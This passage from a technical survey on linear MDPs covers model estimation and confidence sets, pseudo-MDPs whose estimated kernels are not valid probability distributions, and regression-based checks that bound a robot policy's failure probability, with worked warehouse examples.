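Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, introduced MatrixRL, the algorithm behind UC-MatrixRL in the experiments above. It begins with the matrix K = Σ_{s'} ψ(s')ψ(s')ᵀ, which the learner can compute in advance. For a transition from (s,a) to s',

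E[ψ(s')ᵀK⁻¹] = Σ_{s'} φ(s,a)ᵀMψ(s')ψ(s')ᵀK⁻¹ = φ(s,a)ᵀM.

The vector ψ(s')ᵀK⁻¹ is thus a noisy observation of φ(s,a)ᵀM, and ridge regression gives the estimate

M̂ = A⁻¹ Σ_t φ_tψ(s'_t)ᵀK⁻¹, with A = I + Σ_t φ_tφ_tᵀ.

In the warehouse, ψ(s')ᵀK⁻¹ has ten entries, with a 1 for the region the robot reached and zeros elsewhere. If every state-action pair belongs to a single mode, M̂_ij is the number of transitions from mode i to region j divided by one plus the number of transitions from mode i. The targets don't depend on the reward or a value function, so they identify the region even when all regions have the same value.

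Yang and Wang then form a confidence ball around M̂. In one version it contains every matrix with ‖A^{1/2}(M − M̂)‖_F ≤ √β, where β is of order d₁ up to logarithms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected next value of any function V under a matrix in the ball differs from the estimate by at most

√β · ‖φ(s,a)‖_{A⁻¹} · ‖Σ_{s'} ψ(s')V(s')‖.

V appears only in the last factor. If the true matrix is in the ball, the bound holds for every V, including the indicator of a zone chosen after seeing the data, so no covering argument is needed. Yang and Wang assume that the last factor is at most a constant C_ψ times the largest absolute value of V. In the warehouse, this factor is the Euclidean norm of a vector of ten regional averages, so C_ψ = √10. If ψ had a separate indicator for every cell, C_ψ would be √|S| and the bound would be no better than for a general linear MDP.

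With the ridge-regression radius used earlier for the ten hidden modes, and 10,000 transitions from each mode, the error bound for all events at once was 5.9. In the bilinear version, the worst event is always a union of whole regions. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such unions, so the same calculation gives a total variation bound of 0.09.

MatrixRL plans optimistically over its ball and has regret of order dH²√T when both feature maps have d entries. If the same process is treated as a mixture with d² separate weights, the bound for UCRL-VTR is d²√(H³T), which is d/√H times as large. MatrixRL benefits from learning a whole vector from each transition, while UCRL-VTR learns from a single number. Yang and Wang also give a version that replaces explicit features with similarity functions, which allows infinitely many features. Its regret depends on an effective dimension, which measures how many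 directions the data can cover.

Recent work uses the same estimate of M for objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state. Lin and colleagues run the current policy for N fresh episodes and average the features at step h − 1 to get a vector ω̂. The estimated probability of being in state s at step h is then ω̂·M̂ψ(s), clipped to between 0 and 1. The sum of the errors over all states is at most

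C_ψ(√β‖ω̂‖_{A⁻¹} + ‖M‖_F‖ω̂ − ω‖),

where ω is the true average. The first term comes from the error in M̂ and the second from using a finite number of episodes. Because the bound covers the sum, it limits the error for any zone in the warehouse. Lin and colleagues' method for linear MDPs has no comparable bound.

### Sets based on likelihood

Another way to use the full next state is to keep the models that make the observed data reasonably probable. *Optimistic MLE* gives a general version of this method, which does not require the kernel to be linear in anything. For a linear mixture MDP, the set after n transitions is

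{θ : Σ_t log P_θ(s'_t|s_t,a_t) ≥ max_{θ'} Σ_t log P_{θ'}(s'_t|s_t,a_t) − β}.

The sum on the left is the log-likelihood of the data under θ, and β is how far it may fall below that of the best-fitting model. In the two-cell example with 30 arrivals at y in 100 transitions, the log-likelihood is 30 log w + 70 log(1 − w). It is highest at w = 0.3, and β = 5 keeps w between 0.17 and 0.45, regardless of the values of x and y.

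If the robot reaches y even once, w = 0 gives the data probability zero and drops out of the set permanently. A regression ellipsoid only accumulates squared errors, so it can keep a model that gives an observed accident probability zero.

The mixture form makes P_θ(s'|s,a) linear in θ, and the logarithm is concave, so the set is convex. Evaluating the likelihood requires only the d probabilities that the base models assign to each observed next state. This avoids the sum over all next states that slows down value-targeted regression, but it requires base models whose probabilities can be computed, so a simulator that only generates samples is not enough. The learner also has to store the transitions, because the set has no compact description like Σ and b.

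*Optimistic MLE* proves that the true model stays in the set with high probability when β is a suitable constant times log(TN/δ), where T is the number of episodes. N is a bracketing number, the number of pairs of lower and upper bounding functions needed to enclose every model to within 1/T. For a mixture of d proper base models, log N grows linearly in d, up to a logarithmic factor.

The paper also shows how close the members are to the truth. If the learner has run policies π_1, …, π_k, every θ in the set satisfies

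Σ_i TV(P_θ^{π_i}, P^{π_i})² ≤ cβ,

where TV is the total variation distance, P^{π_i} is the true distribution over whole episodes under policy π_i, and c is a constant. On average over these policies, the distance is therefore at most √(cβ/k). An event in a whole episode can be anything that happens along the way, such as entering an unsafe state within H steps. So the members nearly agree on the failure probabilities of the policies that the learner used most often.

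But failures are easiest to count directly for a policy that the learner has already run thousands of times. For a new policy, the bound helps only if the old policies visited states and actions that are informative about the new one. *Optimistic MLE* proves that the algorithm reaches a near-optimal policy in many classes of problems, including bilinear MDPs, but the algorithm still explores to find reward, so parts of the process that no high-reward policy would visit can remain uncertain.

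### Exploring without a reward

In reward-free exploration, the learner first collects data without seeing rewards and only later receives a task. In *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied a demanding version in which the learner must hand over a single estimated transition model after exploring. The planner who uses this model cannot access the environment or the stored data, and may choose any reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step.

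The guarantee holds for any planner that finds a policy within ε_opt of the best one in the estimated model. The planner needs no exploration bonuses or confidence sets, so ordinary dynamic programming or a commercial solver would work. With high probability, the resulting policy is within order ε + ε_opt of optimal in the real process, for every reward function. Earlier reward-free methods for linear MDPs gave the planner all the stored data and required a specialised planning algorithm.

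In their first algorithm, the learner chooses the least favourable target for each state-action pair. In each episode it does the following:

1. For every (s,a), find the function V with values between 0 and H that maximises ‖φ_V(s,a)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. This is the function whose expected next value is most uncertain.
2. Use β times this maximum as an artificial reward, and compute an optimistic policy for it.
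3. Run the policy and add each transition to the regression, with the function from step 1 as its target.

In the two-cell example, the first target is the constant function H, because its regression vector is the longest. By the second visit, the data cover the direction (1, 1), so the most uncertain function is H at one cell and 0 at the other. The learner therefore starts to distinguish x from y without being instructed to. The artificial reward also sends it to parts of the warehouse where the base models disagree, which rerunning a regression on old data could not do.

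After enough episodes, the sum of the artificial rewards along any policy's path is small. This sum limits how much a policy's value can differ between the estimated model and the real process, whatever the reward. The probability of failure is a policy's value when the reward is 1 the first time the robot enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so the same model works for any unsafe region.

The maximisation in step 1 is hard in general. Chen and colleagues describe a linear programming relaxation for finite state spaces, but it multiplies the required number of episodes by d.

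The first algorithm needs on the order of d²H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The second reduces this to d²H³/ε² when d is at least H and ε is at most H/√d, and a lower bound of the same order shows that this is nearly optimal. The second algorithm saves the factor of H by weighting observations according to their estimated variance. It searches for the policy, reward function and model that together have the greatest uncertainty over a whole episode, rather than using the functions from step 1. The least favourable functions at successive steps may not belong to any one policy, so their variances can add up to more than H².

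These bounds let the weights differ between steps. If the weights are the same at every step, the second algorithm's leading term falls to (d²H² + dH³)/ε². With d = 10 and H = 20, this is 120,000/ε², or 1.2 billion episodes for an accuracy of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. By comparison, running one fixed policy about 18,000 times is enough to estimate its failure probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The additional episodes are needed to learn a model that works for every policy and every unsafe region. The 1.2 billion figure may also be too high for safety checks, because the bound allows total rewards of up to H, while a failure probability never exceeds 1.

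## Estimated kernels that are not probability distributions

Planning methods normally assume that every row of a transition model is a probability distribution, but the regressions used for linear MDPs can produce negative probabilities and rows that do not sum to one.

### A three-state example

Suppose a robot starts in state 1, 2 or 3, takes one step and ends up either safe or unsafe. The features of the three states are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), so the true probability of ending safely from state 3 is the average of those from states 1 and 2. The data contain 10 transitions from state 1, of which 7 end safely, 10 from state 3, of which 3 end safely, and none from state 2.

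Plain least squares can match the observed frequencies exactly. If w₁ and w₂ are the estimated probabilities of a safe ending at states 1 and 2, then w₁ = 0.7 and (w₁ + w₂)/2 = 0.3, which gives w₂ = −0.1. The same calculation for unsafe endings gives 0.3 at state 1 and 1.1 at state 2.

The ridge estimate with λ = 1 uses the matrix Λ with rows (13.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 3.5). The feature vectors add up to (8.5, 1.5) over the transitions that ended safely and (6.5, 3.5) over those that ended unsafely. Multiplying each sum by Λ⁻¹ gives (26/41, −1/41) for the safe ending and (14/41, 31/41) for the unsafe one.

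| State | Least squares: safe, unsafe | Ridge: safe, unsafe | Ridge: sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 26/41, 14/41 | 40/41 |
| 2 | −0.1, 1.1 | −1/41, 31/41 | 30/41 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 25/82, 45/82 | 35/41 |

If the true safe probabilities were 0.6, 0 and 0.3, about 45% of data sets of this size would give state 2 a negative least-squares estimate.

### Where the two faults come from

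The negative entry comes from extrapolation. The feature vector of state 2 is twice that of state 3 minus that of state 1, so the least-squares estimate there is 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. Each transition from state 1 has weight −0.1 in this estimate, and each from state 3 has weight 0.2. An outcome that is common after state 1 and rare after state 3 therefore gets a negative estimated probability.

This is almost unavoidable when there are many possible next states. Any warehouse cell that the robot reaches from state 1 but never from state 3 gets a negative entry in the row for state 2. If all 20 transitions ended in different cells, that row would have ten entries of −0.1 and ten of 0.2.

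The missing mass comes from the ridge penalty. Since the rows of the true kernel sum to one, the vector v = Σ_{s'} μ(s') satisfies φ(s,a)·v = 1 for every state-action pair. In the example, v = (1, 1). The sum of an estimated row is then

φ·Λ⁻¹Σ_iφ_i = φ·Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)v = 1 − λφᵀΛ⁻¹v.

Without the penalty, every row sums to one. With λ = 1, the sums at states 1, 2 and 3 fall short of one by 1/41, 11/41 and 6/41. The penalty pulls the measures towards zero and has the most effect where there is the least data.

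More data reduce the missing mass quickly. With 1,000 transitions from each of states 1 and 3, the row for state 2 would sum to 0.4% less than 1. Negative entries can persist at any sample size, although they become smaller.

### Pseudo-MDPs

In *Pseudo-MDPs and Factored Linear Action Models*, Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues (2014) named decision processes whose kernels are not probability distributions pseudo-MDPs. Policies and value functions keep their usual definitions, as long as the sums involved are finite.

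They introduced the idea because an invalid kernel can be a useful approximation. In one of their examples, a system in state 1 stays there with probability 0.01 and moves permanently to state 2 with probability 0.99. It earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives in state 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. State 1 therefore has a value of about 0.01, and state 2 has a value of zero. Deleting the 0.99 entry leaves the row (0.01, 0), which is far from a probability distribution, but neither value changes because the deleted entry only multiplied the zero value of state 2.

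However, several properties that planning relies on can fail, including monotonicity. Raising the value of a next state never lowers the expected next value under a valid kernel, but with the row (−0.1, 1.1) from the three-state example, raising the value of a safe ending by 1 lowers the expectation by 0.1. Worst-case calculations usually pass upper bounds backwards from each step to the one before, which is sound only if the kernel is monotone.

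A pseudo-MDP may also have no optimal policy. Cui and Yang give an example with two states and two actions, in which the same row (−0.1, 1.1) appears:

- In state 1, both actions lead to state 2. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns nothing.
- In state 2, action 1 leads to state 1 and earns nothing. Action 2 earns 1 and has the row (−0.1, 1.1).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the four policies have the following values.

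| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.89 | 10.99 |

The best policy for state 1 takes action 1 in that state, but the best policy for state 2 takes action 2 in state 1 and gives up the reward. This lowers the value of state 1, which has a negative weight in the row for state 2, so the value of state 2 goes up. For any positive discount factor below 10/11, no policy is best in both states, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best in every state.

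The third property at risk is contraction. In an ordinary discounted MDP, each step of value iteration multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most γ, so the values converge. In a pseudo-MDP, that bound becomes γ times the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the kernel. If that row is (−0.1, 1.1), the sum is 1.2, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so differences can grow. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, but the values may still converge, as they do for each of the four policies in Cui and Yang's example.

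Yao and colleagues show a case where value iteration diverges. Two states have the one-dimensional features 1 and 2, and each action has its own weights. The data for action 1 contain nine transitions from state 1 and one from state 2. Least squares gives the row for action 1 in state 2 a sum of 22/13, or about 1.69. This row has no negative entries. The argument that least-squares rows sum to one does not apply here because no multiple of the features equals 1 in both states. If the policy always takes action 1, the values eventually grow by a factor of about 1.38 per iteration at a discount factor of 0.9. When Yao and colleagues solved directly for the value of each policy instead, the planner kept switching between policies.

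### Anchors

Cui and Yang's method of estimating a kernel makes clear when negative entries can occur. They choose K state-action pairs, draw N next states for each from a simulator, and use the observed frequencies as the estimated rows P̂(·|s_k,a_k). For any other pair they find coefficients c_k with φ(s,a) = Σ_k c_kφ(s_k,a_k) and set

P̂(s'|s,a) = Σ_k c_k P̂(s'|s_k,a_k).

This estimate is provably unbiased, and its rows sum to one because the true rows obey the same equation, which forces the coefficients to sum to one. The estimate is also non-negative if all the coefficients are.

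Under the anchor condition, every feature vector is a convex combination of the feature vectors of the sampled state-action pairs, called anchors. Each row of the estimate is then a weighted average of observed frequency distributions, so the estimate is a valid kernel.

In the three-state example, states 1 and 2 could serve as anchors, because the features of state 3 are the average of theirs. The negative entry arose because the robot sampled states 1 and 3 instead, and writing state 2's features in terms of theirs requires a coefficient of −1 on state 1 and 2 on state 3. Features that are non-negative and sum to one, often called simplex features, are therefore not enough unless the data also include the extreme points.

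Sampling the anchors does not prevent negative probabilities if ordinary least squares also uses other data. With ten transitions from each of the three states, every transition from state 1 has weight −1/60 in the estimate for state 2. An outcome that occurred twice from state 1 and never from the other states would get an estimated probability of −1/30 from state 2. Cui and Yang avoid this by estimating the kernel from the anchors alone.

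With finitely many states and actions, sampling every extreme feature vector always satisfies the condition, but there may be very many of them. If the features are a constant and 20 binary attributes, and every combination of attributes occurs, the condition requires 2²⁰ anchors, or about a million. Cui and Yang assume in their sample bounds that there are roughly as many anchors as features.

*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robust planning, assumes that the true process has simplex features and that each of its d measures is a probability distribution. It then considers every kernel obtained by moving each measure up to a fixed total variation distance while keeping it a distribution. All these kernels are valid because each row is a weighted average of d distributions. Under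 the same assumption, measures estimated by regression may still not be probability distributions.

### How often the estimate is invalid without anchors

Let L be the largest sum of absolute coefficients |c_1| + … + |c_K| over all state-action pairs. The anchor condition holds when L = 1. If L > 1 and K is at least 2, Cui and Yang prove that some true model makes the estimate invalid with probability above 1/3 for every sufficiently large N.

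The three-state example, where L = 3, illustrates the construction behind the proof. Suppose an outcome is certain from state 1 and has probability ½ from state 3. Its true probability from state 2 is 2 × ½ − 1 = 0. The estimate is 2f − 1, where f is the frequency of the outcome in N transitions from state 3, so it is negative whenever f is below one half. This happens with probability 0.38 for N = 10 and 0.496 for N = 10,000. The chance of an invalid row approaches one half as N grows, even though the typical error falls from about 0.3 to 0.01 between these two sample sizes.

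The proof works only if some outcome has a true probability of exactly zero. If the state space were finite and every true entry were positive, the estimated entries would all become positive with enough data. But zero entries are normal in large systems. For example, a robot in a grid of a million cells can reach only a few of them in one step.

With K features, one can repeat the construction for ⌊K/2⌋ independent pairs, where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. If each pair gives an invalid row with probability at least 1/3, all the rows are valid with probability at most (2/3)^⌊K/2⌋, so the estimate is invalid with probability at least 1 − (2/3)^⌊K/2⌋. Cui and Yang state in their appendix that this probability is above 1 − (1/3)^⌊K/2⌋, which does not follow from their argument. As N grows, the actual probability in this construction approaches 1 − 2^−⌊K/2⌋. For K = 10, the correct bound is 0.87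 and the limit is 0.97, while their formula gives 0.996.

### The cost in samples

Under the anchor condition, Cui and Yang's bound of about K/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples applies whichever planner computes the policy. A policy within ε_PS of optimal in the estimated model is within ε + 3ε_PS/(1 − γ) of optimal in the real process. For problems with H steps, the bound is KH³·min(|S|, K, H)/ε² samples, and they conjecture that KH³/ε² would be enough.

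Without anchors, Cui and Yang's guarantee covers only value iteration. Different planners may return very different policies for the same pseudo-MDP, and they leave a separate analysis of each planner to future work. The appendix gives a bound of about L²/((1 − γ)⁸ε²) samples for each of the K pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.9 and L = 3, this is 900,000 times the bound with anchors. Both are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller. L enters the analysis because the coefficients can multiply errors at the sampled pairs by up to L.

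Anchors give less protection when the true process is only approximately linear. If every row of the true kernel is within total variation distance ξ of a linear model, the bound on the policy's loss gains a term of 16√ξ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, keeping this term below 1 requires ξ to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷, even though values in this problem can be as high as 10.

### Accurate values from an invalid kernel

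A planner can still find a good policy in a pseudo-MDP if the model predicts the right expectations. Yao and colleagues prove this when no absolute row sum exceeds one. If V* is the optimal value function of the real process and U* that of the model, the loss from using the model's policy is at most

(2γ/(1 − γ)²) · min(‖(P̂ − P)V*‖, ‖(P̂ − P)U*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions, and (P̂ − P)V is the error in the expected next value of V. Only V* or U* has to have accurate expectations. The kernel can be badly wrong about everything else.

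*Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) improves this bound and weakens its condition. A factored linear model computes an expectation by first reducing the value function to a shorter list of numbers, then combining these numbers with weights that depend on the state and action. The ridge estimate has this form, with the values at the observed next states as the list and φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i as the weight on the i-th value.

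The planner can iterate on the short list alone and compute the values of other states when it needs them. It is therefore enough for the absolute weights to sum to at most one at the states on the list and to at most some finite B elsewhere. In the three-state example, the row for state 2 has an absolute sum of 1.2, but this cannot cause divergence if the robot never returns to state 2, because the planner uses that row only once, after it has finished iterating.

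Under this condition, and with a list that contains values of single states, the policy loss is at most

(2γ/(1 − γ)) · ‖(P − P̂)U*‖.

The proof measures how far U* is from satisfying the real process's Bellman equation, which defines the optimal values. Value iteration in the real process is a contraction whether or not the estimated kernel is valid, so a small error in the equation implies a small error in the values. If the model predicts the expectations of U* exactly, U* satisfies the real equation and therefore equals V*.

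With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, this bound is 0.18, while the earlier one is 1.8. U* is also known once planning is complete, so its expectations can be tested on fresh data using the error bound for a function fixed in advance, without a covering argument.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also give an alternative bound, which replaces γ‖(P − P̂)U*‖/(1 − γ) with

γ‖(P − P̂)V‖ + (Bγ²/(1 − γ))·‖(P − P̂)V‖_list

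and adds this up for V = V* and for V equal to the true value of the chosen policy. The second norm covers only the states on the list. Suppose the errors are 0.01 overall and 0.001 on the list, with γ = 0.9 and B = 3. The total is then about 0.07. The long-run factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies only the errors on the list, so accuracy there matters most. But this bound involves the true value functions, which the planner does not know.

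They extend these results to averages over states, because the largest error may occur in a state the system almost never visits. They also show that an accurate estimate of V* does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

### Clipping and rescaling

The simplest fix is to clip each predicted value to its possible range, as LSVI-UCB does when it caps values at H. In the three-state example, clipping changes the unsafe probability at state 2 from 1.1 to 1 and the safe probability from −0.1 to 0. Clipping never increases the error if the true value is in the range.

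Clipping adjusts the expectation of each function separately, so the clipped values may not be consistent with any kernel. Suppose the estimated row for three outcomes is (−0.1, 0.6, 0.5). The clipped probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.1. The estimated probability that one of the first two outcomes occurs is 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for the second outcome alone. Clipping does not remove this contradiction because both values are already between 0 and 1.

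Dividing each row by its absolute sum keeps value iteration stable but can make the predictions much worse. In Yao and colleagues' example with the deleted entry, it turns the row (0.01, 0) into (1, 0). The system then appears to stay in state 1 forever, and the value of that state rises from about 0.01 to 10. In another example, the action chosen in state 1 under the rescaled model has a true value of 91, although 190 is possible. Rescaling also leaves negative entries negative.

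Yao and colleagues recommend instead constraining the least-squares problem so that the absolute weights sum to at most one for every action at every observed next state. The constraint keeps the problem convex, and Ávila Pires and Szepesvári later used the same condition in their bounds. On a simulated cart-pole task, where a controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, Yao and colleagues compared this method with rescaled least squares in 30 runs. They tested each policy 100 times for up to 3,000 steps, and the constrained model kept the pole up for substantially longer. The constraint helps a planner find a policy, but it does not guarantee a valid model because the kernel can still have negative entries or missing mass.

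### Projecting onto valid kernels

One can obtain a valid kernel by replacing P̂ with the nearest valid kernel P̃ in some distance D. The true kernel P is valid too, so P̃ is at least as close to P̂ as P is. By the triangle inequality,

D(P̃, P) ≤ D(P̃, P̂) + D(P̂, P) ≤ 2D(P̂, P).

Projection therefore at most doubles the error. The error can double when the estimated row sums to less than one. Suppose the true row is (0.6, 0.4) and the estimate is (0.4, 0.4). With half the sum of absolute differences as the distance, the estimate is 0.1 from the truth. The row (0.4, 0.6) is one of the valid rows nearest to the estimate, also at distance 0.1, but it is 0.2 from the truth. Projection in Euclidean distance gives (0.5, 0.5) instead. It never increases the Euclidean error, because the set of valid rows is convex.

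The guarantee holds only for the distance used in the projection. Projecting in a value-class distance gives no guarantee for events outside the class. In total variation, the estimate of a general linear MDP is usually inaccurate even before projection.

Projection also determines where the missing probability mass goes. The ridge row for state 2 is (−1/41, 31/41), and the nearest valid row in Euclidean distance is about (0.11, 0.89). This splits the missing 11/41 equally between the safe and unsafe endings, although nothing in the data supports an equal split. A cautious modeller could instead assign all of it to the unsafe ending, which gives an unsafe probability of 42/41 before clipping and 1 after.

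Projecting each row separately can destroy the linear structure. For the least-squares estimate, it gives safe probabilities of 0.7, 0 and 0.3 at states 1, 2 and 3, but the third should be the average of the first two. Refitting the measures with every row constrained to be valid gives 0.68, 0 and 0.34, which preserves that average. For the warehouse, refitting would mean estimating ten million unknown numbers under one inequality for each of four trillion transitions, unless the problem has additional structure.

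### Mixtures with signed base models

In a linear mixture MDP, it is enough to restrict the weights to the validity set B, the set of weights that produce a valid kernel. One can also project a single estimate θ̂ onto B in the norm ‖·‖_Σ. The result is still a linear mixture, and the projection never increases the error in that norm because B is convex and contains the true weights. If the base models are proper kernels, projecting onto the simplex is easier and has the same guarantee when the true weights are in the simplex.

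Ayoub and colleagues allow signed base models, as do Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi (2022) in *The Best of Both Worlds*. Both groups point out that some families of models can be described compactly only if they include invalid kernels. For example, a modeller might start from one simulator of the warehouse robot and add an unknown correction θ to its slip probability everywhere. The correction term takes probability away from the next cell and adds it to the current one, so each of its rows sums to zero and contains a negative entry.

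Suppose the simulator's slip probability is 0.1 on smooth floor and 0.02 on rubber mats. If the estimate from smooth-floor data is θ = −0.05, the corrected slip probability is a plausible 0.05 on smooth floor but −0.03 on the mats. The kernel is valid only if θ is between −0.02 and 0.9. Restricting θ to the simplex would exclude valid negative values such as −0.01. Here the modeller can find B by checking only the simulator's lowest and highest slip probabilities. For arbitrary signed base models, the modeller may have to check every row.

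The confidence set still contains the true model with the stated probability if the invalid members are left in. Whenever it does, the largest failure probability over all members for a fixed policy is an upper bound on the true one. But this bound may be higher than the largest value over the valid members alone, and may even exceed 1.

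## Checking a safety property in a linear MDP

A checker can bound a failure probability in a linear MDP without ever constructing a valid transition kernel. Fix a policy π and a set of unsafe states, and write W_h(s) for the failure probability from state s at step h. The earlier recursion, now indexed by the step number instead of the number of steps left, sets W_h(s) = 1 if s is unsafe. If s is safe,

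W_h(s) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) W_{h+1}(s'), with a = π_h(s),

and W_{H+1}(s) = 0 for safe states.

W is thus the value function for a reward of 1 on the first visit to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. LSVI-UCB needs a reward linear in φ, but here the unsafe region can have any shape. The recursion checks directly whether a state is unsafe, and only the expected next value has to be linear in φ.

### An upper bound by backward regression

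The checker works backwards through the episode:

1. Set W̄_{H+1}(s) to 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones.
2. At step h, regress the values W̄_{h+1}(s'_i) on the features φ_i of the transitions recorded at that step. This gives ŵ_h.
3. For a safe state s, set W̄_h(s) = min(1, φ·ŵ_h + β‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}), where φ = φ(s,π_h(s)). For an unsafe state, set W̄_h(s) = 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to h = 1, and report W̄_1(s_1) for the initial state s_1.

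As with LSVI-UCB, the running time does not depend on |S|. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses this recursion with the sign of the β‖φ‖ term reversed to find good policies from stored data. It subtracts the term from estimated rewards because underestimating a reward is safer than overestimating it.

The proof uses the true kernel because the estimated kernel behind these regressions may have negative entries, and taking expectations under such a kernel may not preserve an upper bound. Suppose every regression predicts the expected next value of its own target, W̄_{h+1}, to within β‖φ‖. If W̄_{h+1} is at least W_{h+1} in every state, its true expectation is at least that of W_{h+1}, which equals W_h(s). Adding the margin β‖φ‖ to the prediction gives at least the true expectation of W̄_{h+1}, so W̄_h(s) ≥ W_h(s). The inequality holds at step H + 1, so by induction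 it holds at every earlier step.

The same assumption limits how far the bound can exceed the truth. The prediction plus the margin is at most 2β‖φ‖ above the true expectation of W̄_{h+1}, so

W̄_h(s) − W_h(s) ≤ 2β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)[W̄_{h+1}(s') − W_{h+1}(s')].

Applying this inequality repeatedly from step 1 gives

W̄_1(s_1) − W_1(s_1) ≤ E_π[Σ_h 2β‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}].

The expectation is over the real process under π, and the sum stops if the system reaches an unsafe state, where the bound is exact.

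Suppose a policy's true failure probability is 0.02, an episode has 20 steps, and the half-width β‖φ‖ is 0.002 everywhere. The excess is at most 20 × 2 × 0.002 = 0.08, so the certified bound is at most 0.10. If the regressions were exactly right, the margins alone would raise the bound to 0.06. To be sure of certifying a limit of 0.05, the checker would need a half-width of 0.00075, which takes about seven times as much data.

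Even a one-step error bound of 0.002 requires a lot of data. In the earlier example with ten hidden modes, where every state-action pair belongs to one mode, 10,000 transitions per mode gave a one-step error bound of 0.087, which is too large to give a useful bound over 20 steps. With the 5% error probability split over the 20 steps, the general ellipsoid needs about 27 million transitions from each mode at every step to reach 0.002.

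Much of that is because the ellipsoid is loose. Since the modes do not mix in this example, the checker can average the targets separately in each mode, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 1.1 million transitions. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) gives an error bound for tabular problems that uses the observed variance. If the targets in a mode average 0.02, their variance is at most about 0.02, and this bound would require roughly 140,000 transitions.

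Running the policy itself requires far less data. About 234 trial runs give a 95% upper bound that averages 0.10. The regression can use transitions from other policies, so it is useful when nobody wants to run the policy before checking it.

### Separate data for each step

The target W̄_{h+1} depends on the data, so if all the regressions use the same trajectories, choosing β requires a covering argument like the one for LSVI-UCB. For targets between 0 and 1, this gives β of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

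*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* avoids the covering argument by dividing K trajectories into H equal groups and using one group for each step. Step H uses the earliest trajectories, step H − 1 uses the next group, and so on. W̄_{h+1} then depends only on groups earlier than the one used in the regression for step h, so it is a fixed function with respect to that group's data, and β falls to order √d. Because of the reverse order, this works even if the person collecting the data kept changing the policy in response to earlier results.

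Each regression now has only K/H trajectories. For data that cover every feature direction well, *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} by √(2d/(cK)) without splitting and by √(2dH/(cK)) with it, where c measures the quality of the coverage. Splitting divides β by about √d but multiplies the bound on ‖φ‖ by √H, so at these rates it narrows the margin only if d is larger than H. If the kernel is the same at every step, though, each regression can use all H transitions from each trajectory in its group, which makes up for having fewer trajectories.

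The policy also has to be independent of the data used to check it. Someone who tries many policies on one data set and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick a policy whose estimate is too low by chance. Holding out some trajectories for the final check avoids this.

### Poorly covered features

In a direction with no data, ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} equals ‖φ‖/√λ. With λ = 1 and a feature vector of length 1, any β of at least 1 gives a margin of at least 1. In the ten-mode example with 10,000 transitions from most modes, β is about 8.8, so a mode needs about 77 observations before its bound can drop below 1, even if all its recorded targets are zero.

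A poorly covered region can add at most the probability that the policy being checked enters it to the bound, because W̄ never exceeds 1. For example, if the robot enters such a region in 30% of episodes, the region can add at most 0.3.

Better statistical methods cannot remove the dependence on coverage in general. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves a lower bound for the related problem of choosing a policy from stored data. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a way of collecting data such that the expected loss is at least a constant times the sum of ‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} along the best policy's path.

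A simulator that can start from any state-action pair solves the coverage problem. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, sample from a core set of roughly d pairs whose features represent all the others. Spreading n transitions over this set in the right proportions keeps ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} below √(2d/n) for every state and action. A real robot can't be started from an arbitrary pair, so someone has to send it to the places the data doesn't cover.

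### What a checker can bound

The basic check covers one policy and one property with a fixed time limit. Several other checks use the same recursion:

- **Properties with memory.** To check that the robot enters the loading bay at most twice, the checker adds a counter to the state. For each value of the counter, the expected next value is still linear in φ, with its own weights. Each step therefore needs one regression per counter value.
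- **All policies within a set of permitted actions.** Taking the largest bound over the permitted actions in step 3, instead of the bound for the policy's action, covers every policy that uses only those actions. This is informative only if the set excludes the dangerous ones.
- **The search for a safe policy.** Taking the action with the smallest bound in each state produces a policy together with a valid bound on its failure probability. With data splitting, the policy for later steps is also fixed before the regression for step h. The resulting failure probability exceeds that of the safest policy by at most the sum of 2β‖φ‖ along the safest policy's path.
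- **Limits on expected cost.** The checker adds the known cost c(s,a) at each step and caps the bound at the largest possible remaining cost. If each step costs at most 1, the targets can be as large as H, so β grows by a factor of up to H.
- **Finite lists.** For N policies or unsafe regions chosen in advance, the checker runs the recursion N times and allows each run an error probability of δ/N. In the version with separate averages for each mode, a list of 1,000 properties widens the margins by only about a third.

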